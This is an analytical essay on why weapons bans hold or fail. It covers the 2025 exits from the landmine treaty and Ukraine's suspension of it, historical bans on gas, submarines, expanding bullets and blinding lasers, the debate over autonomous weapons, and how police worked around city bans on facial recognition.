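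Ukraine joined the treaty in the mid-2000s. Its forces have used antipersonnel mines since 2022, according to Human Rights Watch. In November 2024 Ukraine told the other members that it would still destroy its remaining 4.3 million Soviet-era mines, and that month it accepted new ones from the United States. On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree proposing withdrawal, which could not take effect until the war ended. In July Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation.

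The treaty has no suspension clause, so Ukraine relied on general international law to justify suspending it, arguing that nobody could have foreseen such a war when Ukraine joined. That law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change has radically transformed the state's obligations. ICDS finds the argument hard to sustain because the treaty is meant to restrain the use of mines in war, including during an invasion.

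Switzerland decided in October 2025 to object formally to Ukraine's suspension of the treaty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that in December the members, meeting in Geneva without Ukraine, affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation". They imposed no penalty and asked Ukraine to keep engaging with them. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch had already called Ukraine's withdrawal decree a symbolic move "to gain political cover". That description seems legally correct, but it leaves out how unusual Ukraine's behaviour was. Governments accused of using poison gas deny it, whereas Ukraine announced that it no longer considered itself bound.

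### New mines, but no new minefields so far

Once Finland's exit took effect, its Defence Forces began preparing to buy mines and train soldiers to use them, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Finnish Defence Forces initiate anti-personnel landmine procurement and training*. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that Finland will restart domestic production and build about as many mines as it destroyed. The price is around 100 million euros, according to the Russian service of The Moscow Times, or roughly 100 euros a mine. Lithuania and Poland also plan to produce mines. Officials told Reuters in July 2025 that Finnish and Lithuanian factories would also supply Ukraine, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland and Lithuania set to produce anti-personnel mines*. Finland would be free to send the mines, but Ukraine is still bound by the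 treaty and would break it by accepting them.

None of the five states that left the ban appears to have laid any antipersonnel mines. Finland says it would use them only in combat areas under "emergency conditions" and that peacetime training will not involve live mines, according to NTD's *Finland to Start Acquiring Land Mines, Training Troops*. The Baltic states plan a fortified belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their borders and would add antipersonnel mines only once fighting began. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition of Landmine Monitor, the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found new use by the forces of Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran.

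### Lithuania's other exit, and Washington's changes of mind

Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, whose terms are close to the Ottawa Convention's. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act much like mines. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024 and became the first country to leave the treaty on 6 March 2025, twelve days before the joint recommendation on landmines. Liang reports that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, also spoke that month of leaving the cluster munitions treaty, but Poland had never joined it. Neither had Estonia, Latvia or Finland.

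The United States has stayed outside both treaties. President Clinton championed a landmine ban early on, but at the final negotiations in 1997 his diplomats asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, where mines help guard the border with the North. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. They chose a ban without the exception over one that included the leading Western army.

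Washington then banned landmines by presidential policy, which each president could rewrite alone. Barack Obama limited American use to Korea in 2014. Donald Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. In late 2024 Biden sent mines to Ukraine, which his administration called a "limited exception" to its policy against transfers. Landmine Monitor (2025) counts this as the end of a 32-year moratorium on exports. On 2 December 2025 Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, rescinded Biden's policy. According to Abramson, the directive removes the geographic limit and lets combatant commanders decide where and when to use "non-persistent" mines, which are built to disable themselves after a set time.

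American policy on landmines changed more than American conduct did. Abramson notes that between the 1990s and 2024 the United States used banned mines only once, in an isolated incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and made no new ones. This restraint seems to have depended as much on low demand for mines as on any rule, and the United States quickly made an exception when an ally at war wanted them.

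Stohl, of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, traces the European exits to that shipment to Ukraine. The timing fits, since the ministers' announcement came four months later. But Lithuania's parliament had voted to leave the cluster munitions treaty before the mines were sent, and all five governments named Russia as their reason. The American decision probably made leaving less embarrassing but did not cause it.

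### Are the mines worth having?

The case for mines rests largely on the fighting in southern Ukraine in 2023. After Russia's retreats in 2022, General Sergei Surovikin ordered a layered defensive line more than 800 kilometres long, whose dense minefields helped it do much to blunt Ukraine's counteroffensive. ICDS explains that minefields slow attackers and steer them into ground that the defender's artillery and drones already cover, and that each wounded soldier takes others out of the fight to carry him. These effects should matter most to a small country with a long border, which can use mines where it lacks troops.

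That evidence is weaker than it looks, because ICDS discusses landmines in general. Many of the mines that stopped Ukraine's armoured vehicles were anti-tank mines, which the treaty does not ban. Supporters of leaving need to show specifically that antipersonnel mines stop infantry on foot and stop enemy engineers from clearing anti-tank mines by hand. The argument about infantry has grown more persuasive as Russia has come to rely on small groups of soldiers moving without armour. According to Ukrinform's *Finland plans to produce anti-personnel mines*, Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, has argued that the war shows infantry is still very relevant and that drones have not replaced older weapons.

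Opponents of withdrawal have a good historical case. The International Committee of the Red Cross reviewed 26 conflicts in 1996 and found none in which antipersonnel mines had played a major part in the outcome, though few single weapons would meet that standard. Stohl, writing before Finland announced its exit, thought the other four were very unlikely to gain a significant military advantage. The departing countries would also endanger their own people, since they would be mining their own land. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and about 84 per cent of them were civilians.

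Supporters answer that modern mines can switch themselves off. ICDS concedes that the mechanisms sometimes fail. Finland's first batch may not have them at all. StratPost's *Finland Plans Landmines After Ottawa-Ban Exit* reports that the army wants simple mines first and will consider self-neutralising ones later.

Neither side offers evidence on the most important question, which is how much antipersonnel mines add to a defence that already has anti-tank mines, artillery and drones. On balance the mines look useful but replaceable. But governments acted on their beliefs, which had changed. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig*, a study of Finland by the Swedish defence research agency FOI, attributes the reversal mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. It also lists political shifts in the United States and Finland, and Finnish demography and economics,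 among the reasons.

### Did lawful exits leave the rule intact?

The exits arguably did the ban little harm. The five states gave notice, explained their reasons, and waited the required six months. None of them hid a stockpile or claimed that its mines didn't count as mines. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) describes the five as "legally withdrawing" but calls Ukraine's suspension "unlawful". The text of the ban is unchanged, and it still binds 162 countries, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined recently.

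In their final report in Geneva, the treaty's other members expressed "regret" at the exits and called them a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak. It is hard to condemn a government for using a right that the treaty grants, so a lawful exit attracts less stigma than a breach, and governments that later consider leaving will have noticed this.

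The exits also create problems for allies who stayed in the treaty. Members may not assist anyone in using mines. Sweden interprets the treaty strictly, but its defence plans are closely tied to Finland's. FOI expects this to make it harder for the two armies to work together and says the allies will need solutions quickly. Canada is still a member but leads the NATO force in Latvia, which has left. Governments in this position will be tempted to interpret "assist" narrowly, which would redefine a term in a treaty whose members had largely avoided doing so.

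A deeper objection is that a promise of "never under any circumstances" means less if members can leave when those circumstances approach. The ban still protects a great many people, because most mines are laid in wars that nobody foresaw six months ahead. But for states that can see a war coming, it has become closer to a peacetime rule.

### Why the same states kept the ban on gas

None of the five has moved to leave the Chemical Weapons Convention, although they face the same threat from Russia, which Ukraine accuses of using tear gas almost daily. The threat alone therefore can't explain which bans a state drops. It doesn't fully explain the landmine exits either, because Norway also borders Russia and its government said in April 2025 that it would stay in the landmine treaty. Norway is an imperfect comparison, since its border with Russia is short and remote and the treaty was negotiated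 in Oslo, but its decision shows that a state bordering Russia could feel threatened and still choose to stay.

Usefulness better explains why these states left the landmine ban but not the ban on chemical weapons. Mines help a defender hold ground, cost little and need no special protection for the troops who lay them. Gas would burden the defender's own soldiers, and Russian units have masks. But the effect of usefulness can't be cleanly separated from that of stigma, since the Finnish and Polish governments don't seem to have even asked their generals whether nerve agents would help.

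The pattern of withdrawals is also consistent with Russia's own treaty membership. Russia belongs to the chemical weapons treaty but has never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties, the two that these states have left. Ukraine's foreign ministry complained of an "asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to Global Rift, a complaint that no state could make about a treaty that formally binds both sides. Leaving the chemical weapons treaty would also give Russia an excuse to leave it. But Russia was already outside the landmine treaty when all five states joined, and they tolerated its absence for over a decade. That absence made them more likely to leave once they felt threatened.

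Mines carried a real stigma, and in June 2025, 101 Nobel laureates, including Poland's former president Lech Wałęsa, cautioned against leaving the ban. All five governments gave notice anyway. They may have been more willing to leave this ban than the chemical weapons treaty partly because of which states are outside each one. The United States, their most important ally, is also outside the landmine ban, whereas leaving the chemical weapons treaty would put them alongside North Korea and Egypt and apart from every other NATO member.

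The exit clauses may also matter. A member of the chemical weapons treaty can leave on 90 days' notice even during a war, so no state has to leave early as a precaution. If the Ottawa Convention had the same rule, Finland and the others might have waited, but Ukraine could have lawfully withdrawn in 2022.

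## Do bans last better when they come before the weapon is in use?

Armies had laid antipersonnel mines for decades before the Ottawa Convention banned them, so the five states that left it were returning to a weapon their generals already knew. Campaigners often argue that governments should ban a weapon before any army relies on it. Governments have tried this several times since the nineteenth century, with mixed results. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, they banned gas shells, bombs dropped from balloons, and bullets that expand in the body. Scharre and Lamberth count only the ban on expanding bullets as a success, and those bullets were the only one of the three weapons that a major army was already issuing to its troops.

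### Gas from cylinders

The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* was adopted before any army had gas shells. It banned only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread harmful gas. It bound its members only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if a non-member joined either side. Alfred Thayer Mahan, an American delegate, objected that nobody could show a weapon to be needlessly cruel before it was built, and the United States did not join.

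French troops threw tear gas grenades in August 1914, the month war broke out. Germany fired 3,000 irritant shells at British troops in October and 18,000 tear gas shells at Russian positions the following January. None of these attacks achieved anything. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders and let the breeze carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French soldiers.

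Britain and France protested that Germany had broken international law. Germany replied that the declaration banned only gas delivered by projectiles. This was true of the text, but Germany had weakened its argument by firing gas shells earlier. Britain retaliated with gas from cylinders at the Battle of Loos a few months later, and some of it blew back over British troops. Both sides then turned to gas-filled artillery shells, which the declaration plainly forbade.

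The drafters of the gas ban described the delivery method they expected and missed a cruder one. Better wording would probably not have saved the ban, since both sides soon violated even its existing wording. In 1915 the generals were desperate to end the stalemate and, as Scharre and Lamberth point out, nobody had yet learned how little gas would change. Germany also feared that France would use gas first, partly because of false newspaper reports of a French gas shell. By 1939 armies knew what gas could and couldn't do. An early ban therefore has to survive a period when armies can still hope that the weapon will win the war.

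### Rules that a submarine could not obey

Russia also proposed a ban on submarines in 1899. Delegates, many of whom thought submarines would only ever defend coasts, voted it down, so the older law of naval war applied to the new vessels. Under that law, a warship could sink an enemy warship without warning but had to warn a merchant ship first. It could then search the merchant ship for contraband and, in some circumstances, sink it after taking the crew to safety.

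A cruiser could follow the rules by warning a merchant ship and taking its crew to safety before sinking it, but a submarine depended on staying hidden. Once it surfaced, even a merchant ship could ram it, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly followed the rules at first in 1914, firing warning shots and letting crews leave. Britain had begun arming its merchant ships the year before and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, while assuring the Americans that the guns were purely defensive. In February 1915 Germany announced that it would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. American protests led Germany to restrain its submarines for some periods, but it dropped all limits in January 1917.

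After the First World War, governments knew how submarines would be used against merchant ships, yet they wrote the same rules again. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, but France and others blamed the way Germany had used them. Treaties in 1930 and 1936 repeated the duty to warn merchant ships and protect their crews. When war came in 1939, Hitler ordered his submarines to comply, and the order lasted a few weeks. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. The rules written after the First World War failed as badly as the earlier ones because a submarine that obeyed them still had to give up its only protection, which was staying hidden.

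### Defended cities

The 1899 ban on dropping projectiles from balloons ran for only five years, because delegates expected more accurate airships by then. A second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, but few of the major powers ratified the renewal. The 1907 conference also forbade attacks "by whatever means" on undefended towns. That phrase covered any means of delivery, including the aeroplane, which had first flown only four years earlier, so it avoided the mistake in the gas declaration. But the ban was weakened by protecting only "undefended" towns.

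A German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège early in the First World War, killing nine civilians, and soon all sides were bombing cities. In September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences. The old legal distinction between defended and undefended cities had made sense when an army could march into a town that did not resist. But a few anti-aircraft guns did little to stop bombers, and they were enough to remove a city's legal protection.

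Germany had little to fear from Poland, which managed a single air raid on German soil, but it was more careful with Britain. For almost a year both governments officially limited themselves to military targets. On 24 August 1940 several German crews lost their way at night and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany began the Blitz. Neither government had decided beforehand that attacking civilians was worth the consequences, but the rule depended on accurate bombing, which their crews could not manage.

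### The bullet that most armies had already replaced

For most of the nineteenth century, ordinary bullets expanded because they were made of soft lead. Trobec (2026), in *Old Laws, New Bullets*, recounts that in 1874 Sweden proposed treating them like the small explosive bullets that governments had banned at St Petersburg in 1868, but the proposal failed because switching to harder metal would have cost too much. Smokeless powder later drove bullets so hard that armies had to encase them in a metal jacket, and jacketed bullets usually kept their shape. According to Abbenhuis (2026), in *Bullets That Do Not Kill*, people called the new ammunition "humanitarian" because it made smaller, cleaner wounds. A ban on expanding bullets therefore became affordable only after most armies had changed bullets for other reasons.

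Britain was the exception. Its soldiers in the colonies complained that the new bullet passed straight through attackers without stopping them, and in 1895 the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, modified it to expand. When Swiss and Dutch delegates proposed a ban in 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that the bullet was necessary against "savage races". A Russian delegate called this contrary to the humanitarian spirit of the age, and only Britain and the United States voted against the ban. Colonial war may not have been Britain's only motive. *‘Explosive Missals’* (2014), a study of the diplomatic correspondence, finds that Britain wanted advanced weapons to make up for a shortage of soldiers in European wars too.

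The *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* applies only to wars between its members, and colonised peoples were not members. Britain could therefore join in 1907 and still use expanding bullets against people outside the treaty. Lena Trabucco notes in a Hoover Institution essay that many colonial powers argued that the ban covered only wars among European nations. This limit works like a scope exclusion, but it excludes some victims from protection instead of exempting an army from the ban.

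The ban on expanding bullets has lasted among the states that joined it. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, knew of allegations but of no proven violation in more than a century, and they regard the rule as binding by custom. The declaration covers only war, so it doesn't restrict hunters, who use the bullets, or police. Many police forces prefer them because they stop an attacker quickly and are less likely to go through the body and hit a bystander.

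Police use of expanding bullets has since become an argument against the wartime ban on them. The US Defense Department's law of war manual cites it as evidence that states do not find the bullets inherently inhumane. The United States never joined the 1899 declaration banning them and considers them unlawful only if they are designed to cause unnecessary suffering. Its forces have used them in hostage rescues and counterterrorism. Still, expanding bullets have not spread from policing to the battlefield as tear gas has in Ukraine. One likely reason is that soldiers often shoot at people behind cover, where bullets that penetrate are more useful.

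### Bombs on the seabed and in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to station weapons of mass destruction in space, and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids them on the ocean floor beyond a 12-mile coastal zone. Both bans have held, but they are narrow. Nuclear missiles may fly through space on the way to their targets, and submarines may carry them above the seabed.

The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military equipment from the seabed. The United States refused because it relied on listening devices there to detect submarines, so the Seabed Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction. The Soviet Union also wanted every installation open to inspection. The United States objected, partly because inspectors would have seen its non-nuclear equipment, and the two settled for letting each member monitor the others by its own means.

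Few generals wanted the weapons these treaties banned. Submarines can move and hide, unlike bombs fixed to the seabed, and an orbiting bomb passes over its target only at certain times. The Soviet Union did field a missile that could send a warhead around part of an orbit, but American officials accepted that this did not violate the ban because the warhead would not complete a full orbit. Interest in such weapons may be returning. In 2024 the United States said Russia was developing an orbiting nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that restated the ban.

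### Blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is a better test of acting early, because some armies did want them. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 paper written with a Harvard law clinic, says that China and the United States were developing lasers to injure eyesight in 1995. The Red Cross committee told negotiators that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and that manufacturers were about to export them on a large scale.

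Sweden's attempts to ban laser weapons against people failed in 1988, according to a legal memorandum in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, credit this work with much of the later agreement and describe how the United States went from opposing a ban to leading the support for it. There were no laser victims to photograph, so the ICRC showed the public pictures of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

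Governments adopted the ban in October 1995 as a protocol to a UN convention on conventional weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, quotes the protocol's first article, which sets several conditions, as a precedent for banning something before it exists.

- Makers must have "specifically designed" the laser to blind. A rangefinder that blinds someone by accident does not count.
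- Blinding may be its only combat function or one of several, so adding a second use does not make it lawful.
- The blindness must be permanent. Dazzlers, which blind people for a short time, remain legal.
- The victim must be looking with the naked eye or through ordinary corrective lenses. The definition leaves out a soldier looking through binoculars.

France and Germany wanted to forbid blinding with any device. Britain and the United States wanted to forbid only weapons made to blind, and the United States prevailed in a closed meeting. As a result, a soldier who aims a rangefinder at someone's eyes is not using a banned weapon. With other lasers, members only have to take "all feasible precautions" against permanent blindness, according to VICE's *How the US Quietly Field Tests Blinding Laser Weapons*. The protocol allows lasers that kill, and though it forbids members to use or transfer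 the banned weapons, its first article doesn't mention making or keeping them.

According to Human Rights Watch, by 2015 no country had used blinding lasers in war or put them into production, including countries outside the protocol that bans them. Scharre and Lamberth wrote in 2022 that many militaries could build these weapons but none had fielded them, and they attribute this partly to how little the ban covers. It prohibits lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but allows nearly every other military use of lasers.

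### What acting early gains and risks

| Rule | The weapon when governments agreed the rule | What stayed lawful | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas shells, 1899 | No army had it | Gas released in other ways | Broken from 1914 |
| Bombs from balloons, 1899 | Crude and inaccurate | Any bombing from the air after five years, except of undefended towns from 1907 | Expired, with a renewal that few major powers ratified |
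| Warning merchant ships | The rule was older than effective submarines | Sinking warships without warning | Abandoned in both world wars |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | In British service | Police use, hunting, wars with non-members | Largely kept |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Nobody had stationed any | Missiles crossing space, military satellites | Kept so far |
| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Nobody had stationed any | Submarines, listening devices | Kept so far |
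| Blinding lasers, 1995 | In development | Dazzlers, rangefinders, lasers that kill | Kept so far |

Bans made before a weapon was in use have not reliably lasted better than bans made after. The gas and bombing rules came early and collapsed, while the bullet ban lasted even though British troops had already fired the bullets in battle. The three modern bans seem to have lasted better, but two of them covered weapons of little military use, and no great powers have fought each other directly since 1967. The ban on blinding lasers is the only clear case of an early ban that stopped a weapon armies were close to having.

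Banning a weapon early has one advantage, because fewer people stand to lose. Before a weapon enters service, no unit trains with it and no war plan depends on it. Trabucco concludes that attempts to ban a technology usually collapse once it is central to military power. If that is right, governments have limited time to act. In 1995 the United States had already spent money on blinding lasers but could still do without them. Rich countries also had reason to fear the weapon's spread. Experts at one ICRC meeting expected any technical lead to last at most 20 or 30 years, and Human Rights Watch thinks this reasoning helped persuade armies that they were safer if nobody had such lasers.

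But drafters of an early ban have to guess what the weapon will become. In 1868, British delegates argued that regulating future weapons was unwise because nobody could foresee them. The drafters of 1899 guessed wrong about gas. Coupland and Loye describe a slower failure in the bullet ban, which specifies how a bullet is built. Designers have since learned more about what causes large wounds, and a bullet can now comply with the wording and still cause the kind of wound the ban was meant to prevent.

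*To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use*, a guest post on the law blog Just Security, makes a similar complaint about lasers. It argues that the protocol assumes blindness is untreatable, which medicine may disprove, and forbids blinding a soldier while permitting a laser that burns one to death. The criticism of the protocol's logic is fair, but it doesn't show that the ban has harmed anyone. If blindness becomes treatable, governments will have given up a weapon they were already managing without.

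Drafters can also correct their mistakes. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped the word "projectiles" and covered gas however an army released it, but only after a war in which gas killed about 90,000 people. The balloon ban suggests that a built-in expiry date isn't a safe remedy either, because the weapon may have become useful by the time the ban expires.

### Are lasers a model for autonomous weapons?

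Human Rights Watch offered the laser protocol as a model for banning weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Crootof (2015) disagreed in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, arguing that in 1995 states knew exactly what they were giving up and had dazzlers for much the same purpose. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, are already in use and can react faster than any person. Of the traits that Crootof associates with successful bans, only an active public campaign clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons.

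Autonomous weapons are also hard to define. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that broad definitions include missiles that home in on radar and the automatic guns that defend ships, both of which armed forces have used for decades. Rosert and Sauer argue that autonomy is a function engineers can add to almost any weapon, not a category of weapon. A drone that picks its own targets may look the same as one with a remote pilot, and it leaves no distinctive wound. Inspectors could recognise a blinding laser from its design, whereas a software change could make a lawful drone unlawful overnight.

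Human Rights Watch had already answered the objection that the weapons differ, arguing that the differences make a ban more urgent. That may be true, but it doesn't address Crootof's doubt that a ban would work. Human Rights Watch's reply about side effects is more useful. In 1995 Japan, the United States and others worried that a ban on blinding lasers would restrict laser guidance and rangefinding. They accepted the ban once the text protected those uses, which armies went on developing. An AI weapons ban could likewise exempt remotely piloted drones, if someone could tell them apart from the banned weapons.

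Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. Rosert and Sauer would oblige armies to keep humans in control instead of banning a category of weapon. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by Rosert and Sauer, recommends arguing from human dignity. Campaigners who object only that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians will lose their case if machines learn to do so.

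A duty to keep meaningful human control fits the technology better, but it is harder to apply than the laser ban because "meaningful" calls for judgement, as "reasonable" does in a speed law. An army could seat an officer at a screen to approve a target every few seconds and say that a human was in control. Drafters could set numerical limits for part of the duty, such as how many targets one person may approve in an hour, though armies would then press for high limits.

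## What happened to city bans on police facial recognition?

San Francisco banned police facial recognition in May 2019, before its detectives had come to rely on it. The police department had begun a 90-day test of software for searching mugshots that January, according to Engadget's *San Francisco loosens facial recognition ban to allow newer iPhones* (2019), and it dismantled the servers when the ban took effect in July. Other councils followed, several of them during the protests after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020. By 2024, 21 cities or counties and Vermont had voted to forbid their police to use the technology, according to a trade group's count cited in MacMillan's (2024) Washington Post investigation.

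Police usually use facial recognition after a crime. A detective takes a still from a security camera, and software compares it with a database of mugshots, driving-licence photographs or pictures from social media. The software returns similar faces, and a person decides whether one of them is the suspect. Live facial recognition checks everyone who walks past a camera against a watch list and alerts officers at once. American police routinely search stills but hardly ever use live recognition. San Francisco's ban and most of those modelled on it forbid both.

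### Banning the tool, or its results as well

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 107-19* (2019) makes it unlawful for a city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition technology or "any information obtained" from it. The ban on information prevents officers from getting around the ordinance by asking another force to run the search. Officers who receive a match without asking for one do not break the ordinance, as long as the department logs it in an annual report.

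The ordinance has two less obvious exceptions. It does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and the port. The district attorney and the sheriff also fall outside its definition of a city department if they certify in writing that an investigation needs a particular surveillance tool. The text appears to allow this for facial recognition too, which would let them waive the ban for themselves, although the certificate is a public record.

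The San Francisco Board of Supervisors had to amend its ban within months because many city employees carried phones that unlock by scanning the owner's face. In December 2019 it voted 11 to 0 for *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), which added an exception for devices with built-in facial recognition. The exception does little to weaken the ban, because departments may have these devices only if they bought them for another purpose, cannot delete the function and do not use it.

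But the phone amendment also added words to the ban, which now covers facial recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device" and information obtained from it. Read literally, the ban no longer covers a match from another force's software. The police department has not relied on that reading, and the rule against soliciting matches would make little sense if outside matches were allowed anyway. Still, a city lawyer could use the new wording to argue for a way around the ban. The amendment also prevents people from suing over a violation that the department corrects within 30 days of being told about it.

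Other councils made different choices about matches from outside.

| City | Police use of the tool | Matches from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2019 | Forbidden | Allowed only if police did not ask for them and log them |
| Berkeley, 2019 | Forbidden | Forbidden, but unsolicited evidence about a specific crime does not count as a breach |
| Austin, 2020 | Forbidden unless the city manager approves it for an imminent threat | Forbidden, with the same exception |
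| Boston, 2020 | Forbidden | Allowed if police did not ask for them |
| Pittsburgh, 2020 | Forbidden | Allowed from systems that other government bodies run |
| Portland, Oregon, 2020 | Forbidden | The city also bans businesses from using the tool in places open to the public |

Berkeley City Council (2019) added the word "request" to San Francisco's list of forbidden acts, which makes it harder for police to claim they aren't using facial recognition when they ask a neighbouring force to run a search. Portland went further and tried to stop private companies from producing matches at all.

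The text of Pittsburgh's ban lets police use facial recognition through other government bodies. The ordinance "shall not affect activities related to databases, programs, and technology" that those bodies operate. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the ban under protest, told his colleagues that the city's police were already using facial recognition through the state of Pennsylvania. He called the bill "window dressing", which seems fair on the text alone. The police department told the Post in 2024 that it does not use the technology.

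The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* examined 17 bans and found that officials in six cities believed police could still receive facial recognition matches from others. Some of those officials may have been wrong about their own law. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, said officers could use matches from businesses and other agencies, but a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) replied that the ordinance forbids spending any staff time on facial recognition and has no such exception. A later comparison by EFF, a digital-rights group that campaigns for these bans, found that 12 of 17 bans had no exemption for outside matches.

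The bans differ in enforcement as much as in wording. EFF reports that Oakland lets anyone sue over a breach and that Minneapolis keeps evidence obtained through a breach out of court. The Minneapolis rule gives detectives a direct reason to obey, since a forbidden search could ruin their case.

### Asking the next town

Austin's council had banned police from getting face searches through third parties, but officers did so anyway. MacMillan found that they received the results of at least 13 searches between May 2022 and January 2024 from police in Leander, a suburb. Leander subscribed to Clearview AI, which has a database of billions of images copied from websites and social media. Austin officers had explicitly asked for a search in at least six cases, and it is unclear whether they had in the other seven. One Leander officer ran most of the searches, and Austin officers shared his name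 with each other. In December 2022, a detective wrote to him that the robbery unit had recommended him.

San Francisco police officers asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches at least five times. Two officers asked a regional intelligence centre to identify suspects in robberies and assaults in 2020 and 2021, and one of them also asked the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches returned a match.

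MacMillan obtained Austin's emails through public records requests and from confidential sources. The San Francisco cases were in the annual surveillance report that the police must send to the city's supervisors, and a watchdog group passed it to the Post. San Francisco's ban therefore came with modest verification, although it depends on the police reporting their own breaches. Both figures are minimums, because officers seldom mention facial recognition in their reports, since they treat a match as a lead and not as evidence, and prosecutors in most places do not have to tell defendants about it.

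San Francisco police may also have obtained facial recognition matches from other agencies without explicitly requesting them. Chesa Boudin, the city's former district attorney, said that police sent other agencies "be on the lookout" flyers with a suspect's picture, knowing that someone might run it through their software. The department called this an "outlandish conspiracy theory". But in a 2020 gun case, the regional intelligence centre responded to a San Francisco bulletin with a facial recognition match. The police said officers had already recognised the man, and a spokesman told The Markup that the department would not use such matches in future.

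Neither police department defended the searches. San Francisco's spokesman said that the five requests broke the ordinance, and Austin's said that nobody had authorised the searches there. Researchers who study norms would count those admissions in the bans' favour. But San Francisco imposed no penalty on the department, and its spokesman would not say whether it had disciplined anyone. A detective in either city could reasonably conclude that asking a neighbouring police department to run a search was a minor risk.

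### New Orleans and the private cameras

New Orleans police were already using facial recognition when the city council voted unanimously to ban it in December 2020. They had used it since at least 2018, often bypassing city rules, according to Mills (2025) in *New Orleans Police Continue Using Facial Recognition Despite City Restrictions*.

New Orleans's ban remained intact for about a year and a half. In the first half of 2022 the city had 145 murders, the most per head of any American city. The mayor, the police and business groups argued that a depleted force needed facial recognition. Police Magazine's *New Orleans Council Approves Police Use of Facial Recognition* (2022) reports that the council voted 4 to 2 in July to let police request face searches when investigating violent crimes.

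That listed exception came with strict conditions. Officers had to send a still image to a state centre in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The police had to report their searches to the council and could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool". Detectives complained that the process was slow. By 2025 it had helped lead to one arrest, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

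Meanwhile, some officers had found a faster source of matches in Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by the former police officer Bryan Lagarde. It has access to about 5,000 cameras, mostly on private buildings in New Orleans. By early 2023 Lagarde had added live facial recognition, which now runs on about 200 of them. When a camera recognised someone on the watch list, software sent the person's name and location to an app on officers' phones. Project NOLA had no contract with the city and took no money from it. The Post linked the network to dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people who faced only nonviolent charges. None of the cases appeared in the police department's reports to the council.

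Jason Williams, the district attorney, defended the arrangement by comparing a call from Lagarde to one from a neighbour who sees a crime from her window. The comparison fits unrequested tips, but in one case a detective gave Lagarde pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Project NOLA worked out who he might be, the detective got a warrant, and Lagarde added him to the watch list. Cameras found him a few days later. A neighbour would also have to answer a defence lawyer's questions in court, whereas the city's chief public defender told The Washington Post that Lagarde's group does not have to share information about its matches.

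In April 2025 Anne Kirkpatrick, the police superintendent, told Project NOLA to switch off the automatic alerts, after the newspaper started asking for records. But Lagarde's staff could still phone, text or email the police. In December Lagarde said the group was still sending the police "unsolicited" tips about people they were looking for, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

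Two council members then proposed to legalise live facial recognition. *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech* (French, 2025) reports that their ordinance would have allowed it for finding missing persons and investigating 49 crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The draft forbade using the data for immigration enforcement, but a new Louisiana law made it a felony for local officials to refuse federal immigration authorities' requests for cooperation. One council member said he would vote no for that reason. The council postponed the vote several times. Oliver Thomas, one of the two sponsors, then withdrew the ordinance, and his mayoral campaign told Axios that the proposal needed further study, including of the state law (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*).

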